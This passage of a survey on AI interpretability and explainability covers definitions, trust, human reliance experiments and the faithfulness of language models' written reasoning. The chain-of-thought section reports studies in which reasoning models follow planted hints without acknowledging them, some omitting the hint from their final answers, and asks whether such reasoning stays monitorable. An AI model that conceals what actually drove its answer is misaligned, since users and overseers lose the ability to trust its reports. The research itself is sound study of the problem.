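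The same paper argues that a simple model that needs no separate explanation has no philosophical advantage, because it is also a simplification, in this case of the world. This overlooks that a post-hoc explanation simplifies the model itself. If a court uses Rudin's short list of rules, the list may be wrong about crime, but it shows exactly how the score was calculated. A post-hoc explanation may be wrong about that calculation as well, which a defendant needs to understand to dispute the score.

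How much one can understand also depends on what one wants to understand. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that a faithful description of a reliable model gives understanding in a weak sense. People learn which features or concepts the model uses and how its outputs vary with them. Methods that treat the model as a black box are best suited to showing what it does, and cannot show how it does it.

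Rudin now leaves some room for post-hoc methods. In 2026, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues wrote that models understandable by design are preferable when feasible, but that nobody knows how to build such versions of large language models and many other models. In those cases, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

### Language models that describe their own reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that reads like an explanation of the answer. Unlike Krening's sentences about a game, these steps come before the answer, and the model uses them as input for what it writes next, so they can be part of the computation. But the network also calculates a great deal that it doesn't write out, and the steps may leave out whatever determined the answer.

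Researchers test whether an explanation is true of the model in several ways. Some cut the text short, delete steps or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting the text short shows whether the model needs it, whereas inserting a mistake shows whether the text constrains the answer. Other researchers change the network so that it loses the knowledge behind one step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to do better on one of these two kinds of test and checked whether they also did better on the other. It found the two kinds related but asymmetric, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

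Another approach is to look for contradictions. A model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of these arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases like this with ordinary prompts that weren't designed to mislead the model. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

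The most common test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, he counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint:

faithfulness rate = (influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers)

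There were 10,276 influenced answers, and the overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor. The kind of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
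| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Young used another language model to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. His companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 answers in two other ways. Searching for key phrases gave 74.4%, and combining that search with a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate ranged from 68.3% to 98.9% depending on the method. Young also used more explicit hints than earlier researchers had, which may have raised his rates. A model might also have switched to the hinted answer for an unrelated reason, in which case leaving out the hint would have been accurate.

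A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress this information, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

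*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) corrects for chance switches to the hinted answer by subtracting the rate at which a model picks that answer without a hint. It tested eleven models with simple hints and with complex ones, which a model can use only after some working. With simple hints, all eleven followed the hint without mentioning it more often than chance would explain, though the effect varied about tenfold in size. With complex hints, there was little unmentioned use beyond the baseline, probably because a model that needs written steps to use a hint can hardly avoid revealing it. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points above the baseline.

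*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, another study from 2026, provides similar evidence. It describes 5,100 test cases in which a model could pick up a user's preference from the user's message or from a document returned by a tool. How often a model followed the preference without mentioning it depended on where the preference appeared and whether it was explicit. Two changes to the instructions did not reliably remove these differences. The paper suggests that when adapting an answer takes little reasoning, a model's written steps may be an optional report rather than the means by which it works out the answer.

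Even an incomplete report can be useful evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks claims about why a model gave an answer by changing the prompt and running the model again. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, one could separate true claims from false ones using only the transcript, with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC was 0.87 when the model also wrote out its reasoning, which may have helped. Tools that examine the network's internals did not improve on the transcript in either case.

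Written reasoning therefore reveals the most about how a model solves hard problems, where it has to use that reasoning, and the least about influences that can affect its answer without any written steps. Discrimination of the kind in Lipton's admissions example may well be such an influence, since a model can mark an applicant down for her surname without writing anything out.

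## Rival definitions of interpretability and explainability

Whether a language model that writes out its reasoning counts as explainable depends on the definition. Some published definitions require only that people can understand what the model writes, while others also require the text to be accurate. Rudin's definition concerns the form of the model, so the text makes no difference.

DARPA defined "explainable" by what the user gains. Most later writers proposed new definitions, and they disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" describe a model, a relation between a model and its audience, or the knowledge that people get from a model.

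### Models, audiences and knowledge

Rudin usually calls a model "interpretable" when it is "constrained in model form". The model might be required to use only a few features, to add up separate contributions, or never to lower the predicted risk as the patient's age rises. She says no single definition can serve all purposes, because a restriction that helps in one field may be useless in another. She describes a spectrum, from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models that are only lightly restricted.

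*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, turns this into a principle. An interpretable model obeys restrictions, specific to its field, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. To train one, the computer minimises

average loss + C × (penalty for being hard to understand)

and may also have to respect hard limits. C sets how much extra loss one will accept for a model that is easier to understand. The charge that CORELS makes for each extra rule is a penalty of this kind, and a ban on lists with more than five rules would be a hard limit.

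A computer can check both without human judgment. But the paper concedes that a model trained this way may not be interpretable enough to use. The restrictions are therefore a means to interpretability, and their success depends on whether people understand the resulting model. This brings Rudin's view closer to that of writers who define interpretability by its audience than it first appears.

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", adding "to a human" to Merriam-Webster's wording. They want to test this ability on people, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output or to say what would change it. They also allow measures that involve no people, such as the number of features, but mainly for types of model that experiments have already shown to be interpretable. By that standard, Rudin's restrictions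 are hypotheses about what people can understand, and such hypotheses can be wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, people predicted an eight-feature model's output less accurately when they could see its weights.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" and uses "explainability" as a synonym. An explanation is one way to reach this understanding, and another is to make decisions that are easier to follow in the first place. The definition is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's because it requires the observer to understand the cause of a decision, which a false account does not provide. Miller accordingly distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how it was reached.

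Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), who surveyed about 400 publications, complain that Gunning's definition mentions only understanding and trust, not other purposes such as causality and fairness. The sentence they quote as his definition actually describes what his programme would produce. They too began with a dictionary, and they define an AI as explainable if, given an audience, it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Their definition doesn't name the missing purposes either, though they regard a range of purposes as implicit in it.

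They call interpretability passive, because the model makes sense to an observer as it stands, and explainability active, because it covers anything a model does to clarify its workings. But in the glossary that follows, they define interpretability as an ability to explain, which is active. The glossary also describes an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, yet their final definition does not require accuracy. They also suggest measuring explainability by how far a method reduces a model's complexity. Cutting a model from 10,000 features to 5,000 would then count as a large gain, even if no audience could follow either version.

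Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, are more interested in what people can learn about the world from a model. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Rudin, by contrast, says that explanations of black boxes concern how a model works rather than how the world works.

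Murdoch and colleagues set three criteria for interpretations. The model should capture the relationships in the data (predictive accuracy), and the interpretation should capture what the model has learned (descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness). The interpretation should also give a particular audience insight into a particular problem (relevance). In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same model, but these should be consistent with one another.

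The two kinds of error can add up or partly cancel. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right for 90% of patients, and a short summary of the model agrees with it on 95%. The summary is right about 85% of patients if every disagreement concerns a patient the model got right, and about 95% if every disagreement concerns one the model got wrong. Someone who wants to learn about pneumonia has to know which figure is closer to the summary's actual accuracy. For someone auditing the model, the agreement rate matters more.

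The wording of this definition has since changed. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) quotes it as covering relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". The change would matter for Caruana's age graph, which has unexplained jumps in risk at 67 and 86. If the jumps were artefacts of the model and showed nothing about patients, discovering them would count as interpretation only under the newer wording. The newer wording seems better, since people who audit a model often want to find what it has learned wrongly.

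### Adding completeness

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) think in *Explaining Explanations* that researchers should stop using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. In their account, interpretability aims to describe a system's internals in a way people can understand, and completeness aims to describe its operation accurately. An explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Gilpin and colleagues want explainable systems to be complete as well as interpretable, so explainable models are interpretable by default, but an interpretable model may not be explainable.

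A complete explanation of a neural network always exists, because one can publish all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a widely used image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single picture. A reader working through one operation a second would need about 317 years. The other extreme is a sentence that anyone can follow but that helps them predict almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer more detail to people who ask for it, and they want researchers to evaluate methods along the whole range between these extremes rather than choose one point on it.

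This is sensible advice, but it makes "explainable" a matter of degree, and Gilpin and colleagues give no threshold. If full completeness were required, hardly any large network would count as explainable. They also describe explainable models more loosely, as models that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, or produce insights about the causes of decisions. Read literally, the "or" means that a system could qualify just by gaining trust. They clearly do not intend this, because they call it unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust when users can't understand its limitations.

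### Six definitions applied to five systems

The differences are easier to see if all the systems do the same job, such as deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. The first is a scoring rule learned from hospital records. It gives one point each for confusion, low blood pressure and age over 65, and recommends admission at two points. The second is a linear model with 10,000 engineered features, and the third is a deep network with a LIME explanation for each patient. The fourth is a language model that writes out its reasoning before making a recommendation, and the fifth is a doctor who gives her reasons.

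The verdicts below follow from the wording of each definition, and its authors might dispute some of them.

| Definition | Scoring rule | Linear model | Network with LIME | Language model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin: interpretable | Yes: its form allows only three questions | Barely: it is additive, but far too long to use | No: the network is unrestricted, and LIME adds a second model | No: writing out steps does not restrict the network | Does not apply: nobody designed her brain |
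| Doshi-Velez and Kim: interpretable | Yes: one sentence states it | No: it has too many terms, and few mean much to a person | Yes: it lists a few familiar signs | Yes: it writes plain sentences | Yes, if the definition extends to people |
| Miller: interpretable or explainable | High: the points are the cause | Low: thousands of small contributions | Uncertain: it depends on how well LIME fits | Uncertain: the text may omit the cause | Uncertain: she may have decided on other grounds |
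| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: explainable | Unclear: it is easy to follow but offers no reasons | No: its weights would not make it clear to anyone | Yes, for an audience that can read the weights | Yes, for most audiences | Yes, for most audiences |
| Murdoch and colleagues: interpretable | Yes: it shows which signs go with high risk | A little: further analysis might extract something | Some: it shows what matters near one patient | Doubtful: the text need not reflect any data | Does not apply: she is not a learned model |
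| Gilpin and colleagues: explainable | Yes: it is simple and complete | No: it is complete but nobody can follow it | Partly: it is simple but covers one neighbourhood | Not shown: the text is readable, but nobody knows how complete it is | No: her reasons do not describe her brain |

Some of these disagreements are only apparent, because the definitions are for different words. Rudin can call the network uninterpretable while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it explainable, without contradiction.

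But Rudin defines "interpretable" differently from Doshi-Velez and Kim, and the two definitions lead to opposite verdicts on the network with LIME. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a test of an explanation should ideally not depend on whether the explanation is the model itself or something added to a black box afterwards, while Rudin considers that distinction the most important one. If a hospital's contract said "the system must be interpretable", a supplier could deliver either the three-question rule or the network and cite a well-known paper in its defence.

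The same two definitions also conflict over the language model, and this conflict is more worrying because the model's text might leave out whatever decided the case, whereas LIME at least fits its weights to the network's outputs. Neither Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition nor that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues requires the text to be accurate. Suppose the model recommends admission because of the name of the referring clinic, but writes about the patient's breathing. The patient's family would understand every word, but under Miller's definition they would not understand the cause of the decision, so the model's interpretability would be low. The text might still be a good justification for admission if patients who breathe like that should be in hospital.

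Doshi-Velez and Kim could reply that their prediction tests would expose the false account if the test cases included patients from other clinics. But then the tests, rather than the short definition, would determine what counts as interpretable.

The doctor presents a similar problem. Her reasons may be a justification she thought of afterwards, as Lipton suspected of admissions officers. Even if her reasons are sincere and correct, Gilpin and colleagues' definition excludes her because she cannot describe her own internals. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, propose explanations written by people, such as hers, as an important baseline in experiments that would compare how much human and machine explanations help other people do a task.

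The linear model does poorly under all of these definitions, although many researchers would readily call it interpretable. Rudin's verdict is the least clear, because she lists additivity as a useful restriction. She would probably still reject the model, since it has 10,000 features and she thinks people can handle at most seven items at once, give or take two. Murdoch and colleagues warn against interpreting weights that change when the data change slightly, and many of this model's weights probably would, because its features overlap.

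If "explainable" means that a system produces details or reasons, then even the three-question rule printed on a card is not explainable, although nobody needs it explained. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call such a model "transparent", and they would be unlikely to deny that it is explainable. Counting a model as explainable if it either needs no explanation or comes with one would solve this problem, but the word would then cover two quite different achievements, which was Lipton's complaint about "interpretability".

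### How people use the words

People who work with these systems may not use the two terms as papers define them. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language technology, ten listed as working in industry and five in universities. Ten of the 15 said interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its internals. Ten said explainability refers to explaining a model's output, and one of them added "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Seven thought the two words were interchangeable.

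These groups overlap. Ten people gave each majority definition, so at least five must have given both. At least two must have tied interpretability to a model's internals and also called the two words interchangeable. This is less odd than it sounds, because people often see no harm in swapping words that they know differ slightly.

The majority usage conflicts with several published definitions. If one can explain an output without considering the model's inner workings, a model can be explainable without being interpretable, which Gilpin and colleagues rule out. The usage is closer to that of Rudin, who contrasts interpretable models with black boxes that need a separate explanation.

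Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed fifteen, too few to show what the whole profession thinks, and they warn against generalising from their percentages. They also asked people to define the two words and say how they differ, and sent out the questions beforehand. This may have prompted people to draw a distinction they don't usually make. More surprisingly, people in industry used the words more consistently than the researchers did, possibly because researchers have read more of the conflicting definitions.

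Academic writers also disagree about how the two terms relate. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations), sorts the literature into three positions. In the first, interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and models with transparent mechanisms can explain their outputs by default. In the second, explainable models are interpretable by default. In the third, the terms are synonyms.

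The first position combines two claims that do not depend on each other:

- Every explainable model is interpretable. (Interpretability is a prerequisite.)
- Every interpretable model is explainable. (Transparent models explain themselves.)

Zhong places Gilpin and colleagues in the second position, but they accept the first claim and reject the second, so they agree with half of the view they supposedly reverse. For anyone who accepts both claims, the two words apply to exactly the same models, even if their meanings differ.

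The law has not made usage of these terms uniform. Zhong notes that the transparency requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, depend on how people use a system and do not call for the same kind of explanation for every output. Interviewees from industry told Dhaini and colleagues that they found it hard to work out what laws such as the AI Act required of them. They wanted precise specifications that they could check a system against.

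### Attempts to settle the words

Lipton asked people who call a model interpretable to say what they mean. A new definition can meet this request within a single paper but add to the wider confusion, because readers then have one more meaning to distinguish from the others.

In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) aim to explain every stage of an analysis, from the data to the quality checks. They list 15 definitions to "eliminate ambiguities", but their definitions of interpretability and explainability each rely on the other word. They take interpretability from Doshi-Velez and Kim, as the ability to explain or present a model's behaviour in terms people can easily understand. For explainability, they combine Gilpin and colleagues' work with another survey, and describe it as providing an explanation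 that is both complete and interpretable. They then add that interpretability concerns how a model reached a decision and explainability concerns why, a distinction found in neither definition.

Gambhir and colleagues' 2026 proposal is clearer and covers only machine learning in physics. They use "interpretability" for the ability to understand or approximate a model's structure and how it reaches its output. "Explainability" is the ability to connect this understanding with existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because the equation would have the same form. Whether the value agrees with what physicists know about gravity is a question about the law's scientific content.

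This distinction also fits the pneumonia project. The researchers interpreted their model when they read off the negative weight on asthma, and the doctors explained it when they connected that weight with intensive care. If nobody could connect a pattern with existing medical knowledge, the model would be interpretable but not yet explainable, even if the pattern was real.

Gambhir and colleagues conclude that, in general, a model must be interpretable to be explainable, because one has to identify something in a model before one can relate it to physics. The argument is sound, but it requires only a little interpretability. In one of their examples, a fast network imitates a slow simulation, and physicists can't see how it works but can test it under different conditions to find out where it fails. They count this as some interpretability, and they call such a network explainable as long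 as people understand its range and its failures in terms of the physics it imitates. This makes the distinction less sharp, since testing a black box from outside now counts as understanding it. They also have trouble classifying AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They list it as neither interpretable nor explainable, but in a footnote they describe the biological knowledge that people use to explain its predictions.

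The paper by Gambhir and colleagues meets Lipton's demand within physics, since a physicist who reads it will know what each word means there, but it does not settle the meanings for anyone else. Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions agree with common usage in AI, yet most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed understood explainability as giving reasons for an output and did not mention established science. The physicists admit that it is an open question whether their definitions are good.

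Zhong's framework is more ambitious, because it is meant to describe every method of explanation. It starts from two activities, making sense of information and conveying that sense to someone else. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can get meaningful understanding from an event, a representation, a model or an account. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make something understandable. Five more definitions follow, including those for the interpretability of data, models and explanations. The general definition of interpretability is so broad that it covers a patient's rash, which is interpretable to a dermatologist. Calling a model interpretable in this sense therefore conveys very little without specifying who is looking at it and what they want to know.

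The framework requires anyone who describes a method to state the question, the audience and the context, and then record where each claim in the explanation came from. For LIME applied to the pneumonia network, the record would begin with what the features mean. It would then list the network's outputs for the patient and for the altered copies, the small linear model fitted to those outputs, and the step that turns its weights into a list for the doctor. The record also includes each claim's assumptions and limitations, such as the size of the neighbourhood in which the weights hold. If a language model produces a reason that nobody can trace to evidence, the gap must be recorded as unresolved.

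This is more useful than the seven definitions, and it doesn't depend on them. A hospital could demand such a record from a supplier without deciding what "interpretable" means. But the record describes only how someone produced an explanation. Zhong says that fitting a method into the framework does not show that its explanations are correct, faithful or useful, or that anyone understands them. No one has shown that two people would fill in the record the same way, either. Zhong worked out all the examples alone and says that low agreement between independent coders would count against the framework.

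In a 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers who propose a method to define the problem well enough to specify what they are explaining and to whom. They do not try to give "interpretability" and "explainability" a single meaning, and they do not require the problem definition to be mathematical, especially where human judgement is involved. They recommend the search for the smallest feasible change that would alter a prediction as a model, because its aim is precise enough to test. As an example of bad practice, they cite the claim to extract "human-understandable concepts" from a network without saying what a concept is.

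They turn the request into a checklist for papers. A paper should define its aim precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether its explanations are faithful, name a real use, and test the method in that use. Requiring refutable claims would exclude the unsupported ones Lipton complained of. Requiring a test in real use would change the field most, since they found that only 11% of the conference papers they surveyed included a study with users.

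The definition they ask for must do more than name a method. LIME, for example, requires a choice of how large a neighbourhood to use around a case, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has made clear what aspect of the explanation this choice is supposed to control. Two researchers could both say they are explaining a prediction to a doctor, but pick different neighbourhoods and give her different reasons. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and it is hard to see how they could have known without a stated aim.

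Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that a consensus could emerge without all this, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving on shared tests, while researchers on explanation have no such signal. The reply is convincing as long as people disagree about what an explanation should achieve. But a field with several aims might still make progress on each separately, and the checklist would help it do so.

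Of the three proposals from 2026, this one comes closest to what Lipton wanted, and it adds the question of the audience, which he had left largely open. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow by design and use "explainability" for methods applied afterwards. This is the usage of Rudin, who is a co-author. A researcher who preferred Gilpin and colleagues' terms could still complete the checklist, because none of its five items depends on these definitions.

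## Trust as the goal of explanation

When researchers have to say what their explanations are for, they often say trust. Lipton found this answer in some of the papers he read and asked what trust is. He considered several possible meanings, and the case for interpretability differs for each.

### What it might mean to trust a model

Trust could mean confidence that a model will perform well. Lipton argues that in this sense a sufficiently accurate model would be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Someone can measure how often a model is right by counting its mistakes on test cases, without reading its weights. The argument works only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on, which was not true of the pneumonia patients with asthma. It also concerns only average performance, so a doctor who knows that a model is right 90% of the time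 still does not know whether it is right about a particular patient.

Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands. An explanation can produce this feeling whether or not the feeling is warranted.

When the training objective differs from what people want, trust might mean confidence that the model will serve the real objective. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime rates to help decide where to send police officers. One might trust it to make accurate predictions, but not to account for racial bias in its training data or for its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods. More patrols lead to more arrests, which enter the data for the next forecast. A high test score is no reassurance, because the test data contain the same bias.

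Finally, trusting a model might mean being comfortable handing control to it. Lipton points out that it then matters which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and two models each misjudge 10 of the same 100 scans. One model misjudges the same 10 as the doctor. She loses nothing by leaving the scans to it, since she could not have corrected any of its mistakes. The other model misjudges 10 scans that she would have judged correctly. Together they could in principle get all 100 right, but only if she knows when to overrule the model.

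Lipton calls the first model the trustworthy one, which is slightly odd because it is no more accurate than the second and nobody will catch its errors. He shows that removing the doctor would do no harm with the first model but might with the second. He does not say how the doctor would know when to overrule the second model.

### Appropriate trust

DARPA hoped that explanations would produce the "appropriate trust" that Gunning's programme aimed for. Trust is appropriate when the outputs a user accepts match the outputs that are correct, so a developer cannot make trust appropriate just by increasing it. The match fails when the user accepts a wrong output (over-reliance) or rejects a correct one (under-reliance).

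In an invented example, a system chooses between two answers in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. Because there are only two answers, a user who rejects a wrong one gets the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs the user accepts (of 80) | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs the user accepts (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All outputs the user accepts | 82 | 94 |
| User's correct answers | 74 + 12 = 86 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

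With explanations, the user trusts the system more, in the sense of accepting more of its outputs. Under-reliance falls from six cases to two, but over-reliance rises from eight to 16, so the user's score drops by four points. A researcher who measured only how often users agreed with the system would conclude that the explanations had helped.

With a more accurate system, the same change in behaviour can raise the user's score. In the example, explanations lead the user to accept 97.5% of right outputs instead of 92.5%, and 80% of wrong ones instead of 40%. If the system were right in 95 of 100 cases, this would raise the user's score from about 91 to about 94, although the user would be worse at spotting errors and the system alone would score 95. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore show a benefit even when the explanations have only persuaded people to agree more often.

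Someone who follows a system that has been right 99 times out of 100 has acted sensibly, even if the next output is wrong, so it may seem harsh to call every acceptance of a wrong output over-reliance. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, accordingly expect users to follow an AI when it is more capable than they are. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think the term "appropriate reliance" has become overloaded and propose distinguishing outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the output was right, from strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether following it was a good policy. Outcomes are easier to measure in an experiment, where the researchers know the right answers.

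### Experiments on people working with an AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had made people more accurate, the AI was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time by themselves and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

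Bansal and colleagues therefore designed experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group had no help, a second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of influential words that LIME had picked out. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote them, including arguments for wrong answers.

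People working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). No other kind of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence.

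These averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people would have noticed most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews anyway, and so learned to rely on it less. This fits Lipton's point that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

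The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed its recommendations less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their scores did not improve significantly.

A study at Carnegie Mellon University found that explanations could make decisions worse overall. It concerned people who assign papers to reviewers for a scientific conference, where a program proposes several candidates for each paper and a person picks the best match. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a stand-in task in which participants matched a short summary to one of several articles. Popular explanation methods highlighted parts of the articles. Most participants who saw these highlights thought they were helpful, and they became more confident, but they made significantly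 worse decisions. In one case, the highlights did not clearly mark the phrase that distinguished the right article from the others, which was about rising river levels.

The researchers then highlighted passages that were similar in the two documents, whether or not the model had used them. Participants who saw these highlights did better than those who saw explanations of the model or only its scores. Chen and Talwalkar do not give the number of participants, and the task was only a substitute for the real one. However, they also worked with professional fraud analysts, who judged real past online purchases. The analysts decided no better with LIME or two similar methods than with the model's score alone.

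He and colleagues tested whether people would rely on an AI more appropriately if they could discuss its recommendations with a chatbot. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone, then saw the recommendation of an AI that was 70% accurate and could change their decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot run by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. One of the scripted chatbots asked people to compare the AI's reasons with their own.

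| | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot comparing reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

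All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. People also adopted more of the AI's correct answers, though this increase was significant only for the plain scripted chatbot. The two changes largely cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

The GPT-4 chatbot had the worst effect on over-reliance. Its users averaged 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 for people without explanations. Yet the features they named as important were a poorer match for those the AI relied on than the features named by the other three groups with explanations. He and colleagues suspect that fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding, but they did not test this directly. They also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the experiment.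 If the AI was wrong on three of the ten applications, each person had at most three chances to resist a wrong recommendation.

Participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust changed much less than their behaviour. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was or how much they said they trusted it. A researcher who relied only on the questionnaire would have missed most of the increase in over-reliance.

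Some ways of presenting explanations seem to reduce over-reliance. He and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues, who did this by making people think more carefully about the explanations. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, cite another study in which over-reliance fell when users helped to produce the explanations. However, the chatbot that asked people to compare reasons used a similar idea, and its users kept their own correct answers no more often than people with the dashboard.

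### Combining the results of many studies

Single experiments differ in their tasks, participants and systems, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are better evidence of what usually happens. They convert each result into a common unit, roughly

g = (average score with help − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. In the loan experiment it was about ten percentage points, so a g of 0.5 would mean five more correct answers in 100.

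Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Among about 4,589 participants, those who had an AI with explanations did considerably better than those with no help (g = 0.52). That figure includes the benefit of the AI's recommendations, so Haag also compared people who saw explained recommendations with people who saw recommendations alone. With 7,706 participants, the gain from explanations was only g = 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores vary as much as in the loan experiment, that is less than one extra correct answer in 100.

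Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated the risk that flaws in each study's design or reporting had biased its result. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07, just short of significance (p = 0.06). The type of explanation made no significant difference. Lists of important features, similar cases, and descriptions of what would have changed the output all had small effects or none.

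Haag measured only accuracy, so an average gain close to zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that explanations made them accept more outputs, both right and wrong, as in the loan experiment. The pooled figures do not distinguish these possibilities, which call for different remedies. Haag also left out studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one, so the analysis provides little evidence about learning over time.

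Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) set a higher standard in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asking whether people with an AI do better than the better of the two alone. They analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because experiments with and without explanations may differ in many other ways, whereas Haag compared groups from the same study.

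Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

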